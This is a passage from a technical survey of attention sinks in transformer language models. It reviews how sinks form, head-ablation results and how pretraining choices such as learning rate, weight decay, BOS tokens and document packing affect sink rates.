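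Such an arrangement needs room, because the sink's key must stay apart from the keys that carry content. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with the same total attention width but different head sizes. With 512 heads of 8 dimensions, 11% of heads had a sink. With 32 heads of 128 dimensions, 46% did. (Their measure counts a sink at any position in the first half of the text.)

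### A short value

The sink's value vector comes from the same normalised vector, so it too is nearly constant: $v_s \approx g\, W_V e_c$. Null retrieval also requires this value vector to be short, a property called value drain. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's values are much shorter than average in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-1B, and that the gap is larger for values than for keys. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports a related result for Qwen3-4B and the multilingual model BLOOM, where the entries of the sink's value vector vary much less than those of neighbouring tokens.

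The learned gains may be part of the cause. In the Llama-2-7B example, normalisation alone would allow the dominant entry to reach 64, but normalisation and the gains together leave it at 1.26. The steps so far make the value constant, but not necessarily small. The relevant column of $W_V$ could have any length, and training makes it short.

These measurements support prediction 2, but the sink's value is still above zero in length, and the sink's large weight multiplies it. If a sink holds 90% of the weight and its value is one tenth as long as the others, it contributes 0.09 times the length of an ordinary value. All the other tokens together contribute at most 0.10. The head's output is small, but about half of it may come from the sink, and that half is the same for every text. Whether later layers use this constant contribution depends on its direction as well as its size.

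### When every token is the same

An artificial input offers a test of this account. Gu and colleagues picked a random token and repeated it 64 times. In a model that adds no position vector to its embeddings, all copies start with the same hidden state and hence the same value $v$. Since attention weights sum to one, every copy receives

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v = v$$

whatever the weights are. The feed-forward block then treats all copies alike, and the argument repeats at each layer. The 64th copy therefore has exactly the state of the first one, including its massive activation.

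If each copy has the key of a sink, attention should spread over all of them. It becomes exactly uniform in a model with no position encoding. In models that rotate queries and keys, the share of any one copy among $t$ has an upper limit of

$$\frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi} + t - 1},$$

where $\xi$ is the largest score that the lengths of the query and key allow. This limit falls towards zero as the text gets longer.

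When the input is a single token repeated, the sink rate is 0% in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, compared with more than 90% on ordinary text. GPT-2 XL still has a rate of 62%. It adds a learned vector for each position, so copies of the same token already differ when they enter the model. When Gu and colleagues swapped the position vectors of the first and fifth tokens, the rate fell to 1% at the first token and rose to 58% at the fifth.

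Mistral's result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a text made of one repeated token has no BOS token. Without BOS, Mistral has almost no first-token sink even on ordinary text.

Kiya and colleagues examined the activations in Llama-3.2-3B and found massive activations at every position of a repeated sequence. When they inserted one different token near the start, the massive activations appeared only before that token and subsided afterwards, when attention began to mix two different values. Three of the five models behaved this way consistently, while in Mistral and Pythia-1B the effect was weaker and depended on the tokens chosen. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found that the neurons that mark the BOS token in Llama-2 also respond to repeated tokens. They use this to explain why models fail to keep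 repeating a word when told to.

A sink rate of 0% here means that every token is a sink, although it would usually suggest that heads are no longer dormant. In the Llama models, each copy has the same small value vector that a first token would have, so their average is that same small vector. The heads' output is therefore as small as if a single sink had taken all the attention weight, even though their attention maps look flat.

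### Other routes to the same sink

The sink in GPT-2 uses different components. Its queries include a learned bias, $q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q$, so every logit contains the term $b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$, which depends on the token that receives attention and is the same for every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that in the smallest GPT-2 this term is far larger for the first position than for the others. The first feed-forward block produces massive activations in three dimensions of the first position's vector, and the key matrices map these onto the direction of $b_Q$.

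They then altered one part at a time and measured the attention from tokens in the second half of a 40-token text to the first position, averaged over the heads in most of the deeper layers. Uniform attention would put about 3% there.

| Change | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 56% |
| First position given the second position's vector | 2% |
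| Processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 exchanged | 4% |
| Query biases set to zero | 25% |
| All feed-forward blocks skipped | 28% |
| Key weights for the three massive dimensions set to zero | 37% |
| Key weights for three random dimensions set to zero | 56% |

The sink depends mostly on the position signal and hardly at all on the token itself. But other models form sinks without query biases, without position vectors or without feed-forward blocks, so no single part of this circuit is necessary. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training can build a sink from whatever components an architecture has.

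It is unclear whether a sink needs a massive activation. In trained models, sinks appear in the layers after the massive activation begins. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) takes this as evidence that the activation, not softmax, causes the sink by making the first token's representation rigid. Its proposed intervention weakens the sink but does not remove it.

Training new models gives a clearer answer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed only the normalisation in their 7-billion-parameter model.

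| Normalisation | Largest activation | Sink rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 3,818 | 46% | 10.1 |
| Before and after each block | 520 | 45% | 9.8 |
| After each block, and on queries and keys only | 92 | 42% | 10.0 |
| Each entry squashed separately (DynamicTanh) | 153 | 61% | 10.0 |

The last variant replaces normalisation with a bounded function of each entry, so one huge entry cannot suppress the rest. It has the most sinks of the four. Larger activations can also accompany fewer sinks. For example, training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) tripled the largest activation but lowered the sink rate to 34%. Gu and colleagues likewise found sinks in small models that normalise after each block, where the massive activations no longer reach the next layer.

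Massive activations are thus the usual way for current models to produce a fixed key, and sinks can form without them.

### A default match

The sink's key matches the head's query, and often has the highest score of any key in the text. This geometry contradicts the literal reading of null retrieval, in which a head attends to the sink because no key matches its query. A head with a sink has instead learned a default match, and other tokens' keys have to score higher to draw its attention away.

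The default can depend on the query in two ways. Writing a head's query as its average over many texts plus a deviation, $q_i = \bar{q} + \delta_i$, splits the sink's logit into two parts:

$$z_s = \frac{\bar{q} \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{\delta_i \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

The first part is nearly constant, since $k_s$ hardly changes between texts. It sets the threshold that the total match in the context, $\log C$, must exceed in the sigmoid formula given earlier. If only this part mattered, a head would be dormant whenever the content scored too low, much as in the null retrieval account. The second part depends on the current token, which can raise or lower the threshold. A token could therefore make the head attend to the sink even when a good match is available. GPT-2's query bias belongs to the constant part and accounts for about half of the attention to the first position. The other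 half could come from either part.

An experiment by Peng and colleagues suggests that the size of the sink's term in the softmax denominator matters. They placed eight BOS tokens at the start of a text instead of one. By the argument for repeated tokens, all eight have the same hidden state, so the term grows roughly eightfold. In the earlier example with 100 irrelevant keys, this would cut the weight on a true match from 98% to 87%. The loss on the rest of the text rose from 2.66 to 2.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.44 to 2.91 in Mistral. When they removed the BOS token and repeated the first ordinary token instead, Mistral's loss rose only from 2.39 to 2.44. Mistral forms hardly any sink in that case, so repetition by itself seems to do little harm. However, models rarely if ever see eight BOS tokens in a row during training, which could account for some of the increase in loss.

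A default match also explains why sink rates are high on random text. The sink's key stays the same when the text is nonsense, and the rates fall only to the extent that random tokens' keys match the query better than the sink's key does.

Attention to a sink does not establish that a head searched for something and failed to find it. Training may have set the sink's attention score so high that no content ever draws much attention away from it, and the head would then attend mostly to the sink on every input. On any single text, its attention map could look the same as that of a head that responds to content the text doesn't contain.

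## What happens when resting heads are switched off

To tell a head that always rests from one whose trigger is merely absent, researchers use ablation: they switch the head off and check on which texts the model's predictions get worse. An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, each multiplied by its own part $W_O^{(h)}$ of an output matrix:

$$o_i = \sum_h W_O^{(h)}\, y_i^{(h)} .$$

Zero-ablation sets one head's output $y_i^{(h)}$ to zero at every position, runs the rest of the network as usual and compares the loss or accuracy with the intact model's. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Michel, Levy and Neubig introduced the method in 2019 and found that most of BERT's 144 heads contributed little.

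Unlike evicting the first token from the cache, ablation leaves the attention weights in that layer alone and removes only what the head adds to the residual stream, so it is a more direct test of whether the head contributes anything. To a first approximation, it changes the loss by

$$\Delta L \approx -\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i^{(h)}} \cdot y_i^{(h)} .$$

A head that performs a no-op at every position has output vectors with small norms, and removing it should be harmless. Removing a head whose outputs have large norms can also be harmless, if those outputs point in directions that hardly affect the loss on the text being tested.

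The measured effect of switching off a head depends on where its output is set to zero. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a slice of the layer's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads. In the smallest GPT-2, the effects measured with this code for the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the incorrect and correct rankings had no heads in common in their top five. The large ablation studies below remove heads before the mixing.

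### A code head and an apostrophe head

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* shows that layer 16, head 25 of Llama-2-7B (counting from zero) attends mainly to the sink on Wikipedia articles and to other tokens on code from GitHub. Zeroing the head's output raises the loss considerably on GitHub text but hardly at all on Wikipedia, so the head adds little while it rests, as prediction 1 requires.

Head 28, another head in the same layer, is more dormant on GitHub text and more active on Wikipedia, which is evidence against the explanation that code weakens sinks in general. Both heads receive the same hidden states, so the difference must come from their own weights. Head 20, also in that layer, is active on some inputs and dormant on others, with no clear difference between the two sources.

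These cases show that the behaviour exists in a trained model, but not how common it is, because the researchers looked specifically for heads of this kind. The comparison is between kinds of text, so it also does not show which tokens in a program the code head responds to, or whether the head is looking up a match among them.

The trigger is much clearer for a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and otherwise it attends to BOS. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* calls the head a natural example of Bigram-Backcopy, a toy task in which certain tokens trigger copying. In the example text, BOS has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. The head therefore adds very little by default and a lot when it attends to an apostrophe, which is consistent with predictions 1 and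 2. This evidence comes from attention weights and value lengths, not from removing the head.

No feed-forward block runs before the first attention layer, so this sink can't depend on a massive activation from such a block. The BOS key and value must come directly from the token's embedding. The same holds for head 31 in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* also found a BOS value close to zero.

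### How many heads a model can spare

A head is inactive on a given input if the model does about as well without it. "Dormant" describes what the head itself does, so a head can be either one without the other. A head may rest at nearly every position but make one contribution that is essential to the model's performance. Another may read content and produce a large output that makes little difference to how well the model does on that input.

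Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, measured inactivity in 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. They compared six ways of guessing which heads are inactive:

| Score | What marks a head as possibly inactive |
|---|---|
| First-token weight | High average attention to the first token |
| Entropy | Attention concentrated on a few tokens, wherever they are |
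| First-token value | A short value vector at the first token |
| Average value | Short value vectors on average |
| Last output | A short head output at the last position |
| Average output | Short head outputs on average |

Each score also has a version that divides it by the average for the head's layer, which makes 12 in total.

The main test used MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, with five solved examples in each prompt. For each prompt, the researchers recomputed the scores and zeroed all heads that passed a threshold, at all positions at once. By varying the threshold, they removed up to about 30% of the heads. For each score, they recorded the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's. They repeated the test on PIQA, which covers everyday physical knowledge, and WinoGrande, which asks what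 a pronoun refers to.

The table shows some of the results as percentages of heads removed. "Best other" is the best of the 11 scores other than first-token weight.

| Model | MMLU: first-token weight | MMLU: best other | PIQA: first-token weight | PIQA: best other | WinoGrande: first-token weight | WinoGrande: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 6.9 | 17.1 |
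| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.0 | 11.0 | 31.3 | 25.4 | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5 | 19.5 | 2.5 | 26.8 | 3.0 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 6.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0 | 9.9 | 0.0 | 26.1 | 10.8 | 10.3 |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6 | 12.2 | 10.0 | 21.4 | 6.9 | 14.5 |

On MMLU, the models could do without 12.2% of their heads on average. First-token weight identified only 4.6%, missing inactive heads that made up more than 7% of the total. A head's average output relative to its layer was the best score for 8 of the 14 models, and first-token weight was best for three. The comparison somewhat favors the alternatives because it compares the best of 11 scores for each model with first-token weight alone. However, this selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the same score was best in most models.

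This is partly because the first token isn't always the sink. OLMo-2 models use additional sink tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token, so a low first-token weight in these models doesn't mean that a head is active. Fu and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own estimates of how active heads are.

But the scores also select different heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set every threshold to select about 10% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads. For each of the other kinds of score, fewer than 19% of the selected heads were also among those with the most first-token attention, compared with the 10% expected from picking at random. This seems to contradict prediction 2, since heads with the most weight on an empty sink should have the shortest outputs.

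The way the scores measure length could explain much of this. If all heads in a layer are resting, all their outputs are short, so none is short relative to the layer's average. But raw lengths vary so much with depth that a fixed threshold mostly separates one layer from another. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1.0 could be the longest in the first layer and the shortest in the last. Prediction 2 is about how a head's output while resting compares with its output while active, which none of the 12 scores measures.

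A low output score also doesn't mean that a head outputs almost nothing. Selecting 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU required a threshold of 46% of the layer's average output. The model can do without about 20% of its heads, so many of those probably output less than other heads in their layer without being no-ops.

### Why a high sink rate is compatible with few removable heads

Peng and colleagues measured a sink rate of 94% in Llama-3.1-8B, yet Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove only 17% of its heads. These figures don't conflict, for several reasons.

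The sink rate uses a low threshold. A head meets it by putting just over 30% of its weight on an empty sink at every position, although it still produces about 70% of the output it would have without the sink. The usual sink rate is also measured on texts of 64 tokens, while MMLU prompts with five examples are about 3,000 tokens long. At that length, some of the 15% of heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with the most first-token attention give the first token an average weight of only 0.08.

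A head can also rest at most positions and still matter at a few. Suppose a prompt of 3,000 tokens contains 20 apostrophes. The apostrophe head would rest at more than 99% of positions, its average output would be tiny, and it would rank near the top of any list of sink heads. Removing it would still delete 20 updates, one of which might be needed for the answer. In Mistral-7B, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* identifies 16 heads that help predict the next token by finding an earlier occurrence of the current one. A copying rule based on these heads applies at only 10% to 20% of positions. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, likewise found that a head tends to have a sizeable direct effect on the correct next token at only a few positions.

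Finally, small losses add up when many heads are removed at once. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. MMLU accuracy stayed near its original level whenever the removed head had a strong BOS sink, while removing heads with weak sinks had more varied effects. This agrees with null retrieval, but removing one head at a time is not a very sensitive test. If removing 17% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B (175 heads) lowers accuracy by one percentage point, the average loss is about 0.006 points per head. Removing a head ten times as important would change the answers to only about eight of the 14,042 questions, but removing a few hundred such heads could lower accuracy by more than ten points.

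### What multiple-choice accuracy misses

In the MMLU test, the model reads the prompt once, and only its prediction at the last position counts. Outputs at earlier positions matter only if later layers carry their information to that position. So a head may be inactive because answering the question doesn't require what it does.

Removing heads that attend strongly to the first token can do more damage when a model has to write text than when it answers multiple-choice questions. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* ranked heads by their BOS attention on MMLU and permanently removed the top 12.5%. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 64.9% to 64.3%, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems that need written solutions, fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. The damage varies between models, and Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on GSM8K fell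 only from 71.5% to 66.7%.

The result for Qwen has two possible explanations. Heads that rest on MMLU may become active on written arithmetic, as expected from prediction 1. Or the heads may always contribute a little, so that removing them causes small errors that accumulate. If removal adds a 1% risk of a fatal mistake at each token, only 37% of otherwise correct 100-token solutions stay correct, a drop about the size of Qwen's. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues left generation out of their study because wrongly removing one head can ruin the rest of a text. They choose which heads to remove for each prompt, and choosing again at each generation step would help to separate the two explanations.

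Accuracy also misses damage that doesn't change the model's preferred answer. Huang therefore recommends measuring the log-probability of the correct answer, which also reflects a loss of confidence. Removing 25% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads, chosen by their BOS attention, lowered its average multiple-choice accuracy from 67.3% to 63.1% but raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.7 to 20.6. Removing some of the heads in the main study's 12% may likewise make the model less certain without changing its answers.

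### Zero as a replacement, and repair by other heads

Setting an output to zero can put the network in a state it never met in training. A common alternative is mean-ablation, which replaces the output with its average over many texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a head's output into a constant part and a part that depends on the input:

$$y^{(h)}(x) = \mu^{(h)} + \delta^{(h)}(x) .$$

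Zero-ablation removes both the head's mean output $\mu$ and its deviation from that mean, $\delta$, while mean-ablation removes only $\delta$. For a head that always rests, $\mu$ is largely the sink's value times its attention weight. If the head is retrieving nothing, this constant is negligible and the two methods should do equally little harm. If the sink acts as a bias, zero-ablation should do more harm than mean-ablation.

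*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the methods on the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K. Performance fell by 41% with zeros and by 36% with averages, a difference within the variation between runs. But these heads were selected for their importance, so we can infer little from the result about the constant part of a dormant head.

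Other components may also take over from a missing head. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that removing one attention layer causes another to compensate. Rushing and Nanda measured this for single heads by replacing a head's output with its output on an unrelated text. They compared the fall in the correct token's score with the head's original direct contribution to it. If a head had contributed 0.5 and the score fell by only 0.2, the rest of the network had repaired 0.3. They found such repair when they replaced many of the later-layer heads in several models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token.

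Normalisation alone may account for about 30% of the repair. Removing a head usually shortens the residual vector, and the final normalisation then scales up everything that remains. A head can therefore count as inactive even though it contributed to the model's output, so the share of inactive heads is an upper limit on the share that contribute nothing. This matters less for a dormant head with a very short output vector, because removing it leaves later layers little to compensate for.

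### Strong sinks in heads that matter

Removing a head with a strong sink can lower accuracy. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, ablated single heads of Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, audio and text. They tested whether sounds lead it to report things that are not in the video. Removing a head with an average sink weight of 0.76 improved accuracy by 0.9%, but removing one with a weight of 0.78 lowered it by 3.4%, and removing one with a weight of 0.88 lowered it by 2.6%. These are three of hundreds of heads, so chance may explain some of the contrast, but they show that a strong sink does not prove a head is dispensable.

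Yoo and colleagues conclude that the sink's value carries useful information, which would violate prediction 2, but their results don't establish this. An average weight of 0.88 on the sink leaves 12% for other tokens, and that 12% may fall at the positions that determine the answer. Zeroing the whole head removes the contributions of both the sink and the other tokens. Testing prediction 2 by intervention would require removing only the sink's value while keeping all attention weights unchanged.

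Models show the same pattern early in training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked heads by how much ablating them changed the probability of the correct token. In early checkpoints, many of the highest-ranked heads attended to the first token from every position. The study excluded these heads from further analysis to focus on heads with interpretable behaviour, so what they contributed is unclear.

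## When sinks appear during pretraining

Finished models differ in size, data and architecture at once, so comparing them cannot show what produces a sink. Gu and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch and changed one factor at a time. Their basic model follows the design of Llama 2 but has only 10 layers of 8 heads and about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They trained it for 20,000 steps of about a million tokens each, or roughly four passes through 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, papers and code.

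Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and kept spreading. By the end of pretraining, 18% of the heads had a sink on 64-token texts without a BOS token, compared with 92% in Llama-2-7B.

### Lookups and sinks over the course of training

If sinks exist to handle failed lookups, a model should develop lookups before sinks. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tested saved checkpoints of three models on sequences of 256 random tokens. The models each use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE, a version of OLMo that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward parameters. Xu counted a head as a sink head if the first token was its preferred target and received at least 30 times the attention of an average token. An attention weight slightly above 10% can meet that threshold, so the resulting shares of sink heads are not comparable with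 the usual sink rate.

| Training tokens so far | Pythia-1B | OLMo-1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 11% | – | – |
| 20–23 billion | – | 0% | 4% |
| 80 billion | 46% | – | – |
| 104–117 billion | – | 7% | 42% |
| 264 billion | – | 70% | – |
| 300–419 billion | 58% (end) | – | 51% |
| 1.4–1.7 trillion | – | 81% | 72% |
| 3.0–3.4 trillion | – | 81% (end) | 74% |
| 5.1 trillion | – | – | 76% (end) |

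Xu describes a gradual rise in Pythia and OLMoE and a sharp transition in OLMo, but OLMo's rise looks sudden mainly because the checkpoints are spaced on a logarithmic scale. The two checkpoints on either side of the jump are 147 billion tokens apart. The average gain between them is 0.43 percentage points per billion tokens, slightly less than Pythia's 0.48 between 6 and 80 billion tokens.

The lookups in this comparison are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. OLMo had three clear induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but it took until 264 billion for half of its heads to become sink heads. For OLMoE the figures are 20 and 419 billion. In both models the induction heads came first, as null retrieval requires. Xu's estimate that sinks form 10 to 20 times later is less certain, because it compares when three induction heads appear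 with when half of all heads become sink heads. OLMoE had 10% sink heads at 41 billion tokens, only about twice as late as its induction heads, and Pythia reached both milestones at the same checkpoint.

Some early induction heads later became sink heads. Switching off three such heads in Pythia when they first appeared lowered accuracy on a synthetic copying task by 10.2 percentage points. Switching them off at the end of training had no measurable effect, but the whole model then scored only about 4% to 5% on this task, so accuracy had little room to fall. The test texts contained the repeated token that should trigger an induction head, but these heads still attended to the first token. They had apparently lost their old function, whereas under prediction 1 they would only be inactive until triggered. They may have acquired another trigger that random tokens do not contain. In all three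 models, every head that became a sink head remained one at all later checkpoints.

Sinks formed first in the middle of the network. OLMo's layer 4 had its first sink head at 10 billion tokens, while layer 2 had none until 264 billion. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also reports that attention to the first token rises sharply in the middle and late layers of a model with the architecture of Pythia-410M. Xu found no sink heads in the first two layers at any checkpoint and considers this an architectural limit. It cannot be a general limit, since Gemma 7B and Llama-3.1-8B have first-layer heads that attend mostly to the BOS token.

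### Learning rate and weight decay

The learning rate sets the size of each update to the weights. At lower rates, sinks appeared later in Gu and colleagues' models, and there were fewer of them at the end of training, even when the models trained longer to make up for the smaller updates.

| Learning rate | Steps | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 10,000 | 23.4% | 3.79 |
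| 0.0008 | 20,000 | 32.2% | 3.70 |
| 0.0004 | 20,000 | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.0002 | 20,000 | 11.2% | 3.78 |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 16.8% | 3.68 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 2.9% | 3.92 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 6.3% | 3.67 |

The model with the lowest loss has a sink rate of 6.3%, so at this size a model can predict well with few sinks.

Weight decay has a stronger effect. The sink rate was 15% with no decay, 18% at the default strength of 0.1 and 41% at 0.5, where the loss had risen slightly, from 3.72 to 3.80. Training deteriorated at higher strengths, with a loss of 4.23 and a sink rate of 6% at a strength of 2, and no sinks at 5.

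Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a similar pattern for the learning rate in their 7-billion-parameter model. The sink rate rose from 19% to 52% as the learning rate increased from 0.000075 to 0.0006, then fell to 39% at 0.0012. Perplexity was also best at 0.0006. They conclude that the sink rate indicates how well optimisation is going.

One of their own runs contradicts this. Training normally lowers the learning rate towards the end, and when they kept it constant, the sink rate rose from 46% to 57% while perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.7. Gu and colleagues trained a small model that did very badly, with a loss of 5.45, but still had a sink rate of 36%. They also note that Meta's OPT models have stronger sinks than Pythia models of similar size but do about equally well on a test of common sense. A high learning rate, more steps and a constant learning rate all let the weights move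 further from their starting values, and sinks may depend more on this distance than on how good the model is.

### Data, attention windows and positional encodings

Gu and colleagues also reduced the amount of data while keeping the number of training steps the same. With only 50 or 100 million tokens, the model saw each text hundreds of times and the sink rate stayed below 1%. They attribute this to the lack of data and not to overfitting, in which a model memorises its training texts and gets worse on new ones. The experiment does not separate the two well, because overfitting began between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when sinks would normally appear. A model that reproduces memorised text may also rely less on general lookups, and so have less need of a fallback for when those lookups fail.

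Very small attention windows also prevent sinks, although the measurement may exaggerate the effect. In a 64-token test text with a window of 32, tokens in the second half cannot attend to the first token. A head that gave the first token half of its attention weight whenever possible would therefore average only about 26% over the whole text, below the 30% threshold for a sink.

When the window is large enough for a sink to form, positions too far along to attend to the first token typically have no sink on the oldest token in their window. To become a sink, a token therefore needs the hidden state of a true first token, and being the oldest in the window is not enough. Null retrieval implies that heads at these later positions need some other empty option when nothing matches, but Gu and colleagues do not report one.

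Positional encodings matter much less. The sink rate was 20% without any encoding, 18% with the rotations that Llama uses, and 21% with a fixed penalty on distant tokens. It was 33% with a fixed or learned position vector added to each embedding, and 36% with learned adjustments for distance, though that last model trained badly. A model with no positional encoding can still identify the first token through the causal mask, so this result supports the earlier account of the sink's origin.

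Sinks also still appeared with different batch sizes (16% to 18%), six feed-forward activation functions (14% to 18%), normalisation after each block (14%) and a single head per layer (20%). Apart from narrow windows, the architectural changes that removed the first-token sink altered attention itself, such as by adding a key bias or dropping the requirement that weights sum to one.

### What decides where the sink forms

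Changing the first few tokens of every training text can move the sink. The table shows sink rates by position in Gu and colleagues' models.

| Change to the training texts | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | – | – |
| Random first token | 27% | – | – |
| Random second token | 21% | – | – |
| Random first and second tokens | 2% | 14% | – |
| Same token always first | 74% | 0% | 0% |
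| Same token always second | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| Same token always third | 0% | 0% | 70% |

A token that is the same in every text attracts the sink at any of the first three positions, and about four times as many heads use it as use an ordinary first token. One likely reason is that a fixed token always has the same embedding. An ordinary first token differs from text to text, so the network has to suppress its content before the token can provide a constant key and value.

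The runs with random tokens are harder to explain because they only partly fit the idea that models prefer uninformative tokens as sinks. Making the first token random made it useless for predicting the rest of the text and raised the sink rate, which fits that idea. But when only the second token was random, the sink stayed on the first, which carried information. When both were random, the sink moved to the second, although neither was more informative than the other.

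In another variant, prefix language modelling, the first five tokens could all attend to one another, so the first token no longer attended only to itself. These five tokens did not count towards the loss. Each text still had a single sink, but it could be any of the five. A sink can therefore form without a token that attends only to itself, though having such a token helps determine where the sink appears.

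*Attention Needs to Focus* extended the fixed-token experiment by inserting the same mask token further into the text. The mask token became the sink when it was near the start, but from about position 16 onwards the first token remained the sink. Visibility to later queries can explain only part of this, because in a text of 512 tokens, all but the first 3% of positions can attend to a token at position 16. A mask token placed later also attends to a larger and more varied set of earlier tokens, which may make its hidden state less constant, but no experiment has tested this.

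Prediction 3 is only partly correct, because training selects a token that nearly every position can attend to and that the model can easily make constant.

### The BOS token and how documents are packed

Training software usually joins documents into one long sequence and cuts it into chunks of equal length, so most chunks start in the middle of a document. A causal mask then lets tokens attend to unrelated documents earlier in the chunk. Some developers prevent this by restricting each token's attention to its own document.

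*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* compared these choices in models of about 120 million parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens with a context of 2,048. The test texts were 512 to 2,048 tokens long.

| Attention during training | BOS token during training | BOS in test text? | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chunk | None (only an end-of-document marker) | yes (the marker) | 65% | 2.69 |
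| Whole chunk | None (only an end-of-document marker) | no | 65% | 2.70 |
| Whole chunk | Always first in the chunk | yes | 91% | 2.69 |
| Whole chunk | Always first in the chunk | no | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Own document | None (only an end-of-document marker) | no | 28% | 2.67 |
| Own document | Before each document | yes | 83% | 2.67 |
| Own document | Before each document | no | 50% | 2.68 |
| Own document | Always first in the chunk | yes | 91% | 2.67 |
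| Own document | Always first in the chunk | no | 0% | 7.78 |

The loss hardly changes as the sink rate ranges from 28% to 91%, as long as the test text resembles the training data. A model that has always seen BOS first behaves very differently without it. A loss of 2.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 15, and a loss of 7.56 to about 1,900.

This resembles the collapse after evicting the first tokens from the cache, but here the model processes the text from scratch. The new first token attends only to itself, as any first token does, but still does not become a sink. A model therefore has to learn to build a sink from position alone, and apparently does not learn this if it can always rely on BOS. Llama-3.1-8B keeps most of its sinks without BOS, possibly because many of its training chunks began in the middle of a document.

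Losing the first-token sink does not always cause a collapse. In tests by Peng and colleagues, Mistral also lost nearly all its first-token sinks without BOS, but its loss on short texts fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. The first period may have served as the sink instead, whereas the small model had never needed a substitute.

Peng and colleagues also trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters with and without BOS. After 20 billion tokens, the sink rate was 36% with BOS and 10% without it. After 100 billion, it was 77% and 80%. A fixed first token thus speeds up sink formation but makes little difference to the sink rate by 100 billion tokens. At 20 billion tokens, the two models averaged 51.2% and 51.4% on six benchmarks, so having fewer sinks did not hurt the performance of the model without BOS.

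They explain the delay by what the model must predict at the first position. After BOS, the best prediction is the same for every text, and the model soon learns it. When the first token is an ordinary one, the best prediction varies between texts, and learning these predictions could interfere with learning the sink. If so, removing the prediction at BOS from the loss should produce sinks even faster. They tried this at three learning rates. The sink rate fell at two of them, from 54% to 51% and from 68% to 55%, and rose as the explanation predicts only at the third, from 33% to 57%.

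### Conflicting results on context length

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* also describes models trained with different context lengths on 5 billion tokens each. Those with a context of 128 tokens formed almost no sinks, and longer contexts produced more of them, up to a plateau, although validation losses were similar. The paper attributes the trend to over-mixing, which should get worse as context length increases. The trend is harder to explain by null retrieval, because a head that can search only 128 tokens should fail to find a match more often than one that can search a longer context.

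Sun, Canziani and colleagues got a different result with their 7-billion-parameter model. They varied which positions in the text counted towards the training loss.

| Positions that counted | Sink rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42% | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46% | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1% | 10.6 |
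| 2,048 to 6,144 | 6% | 10.0 |

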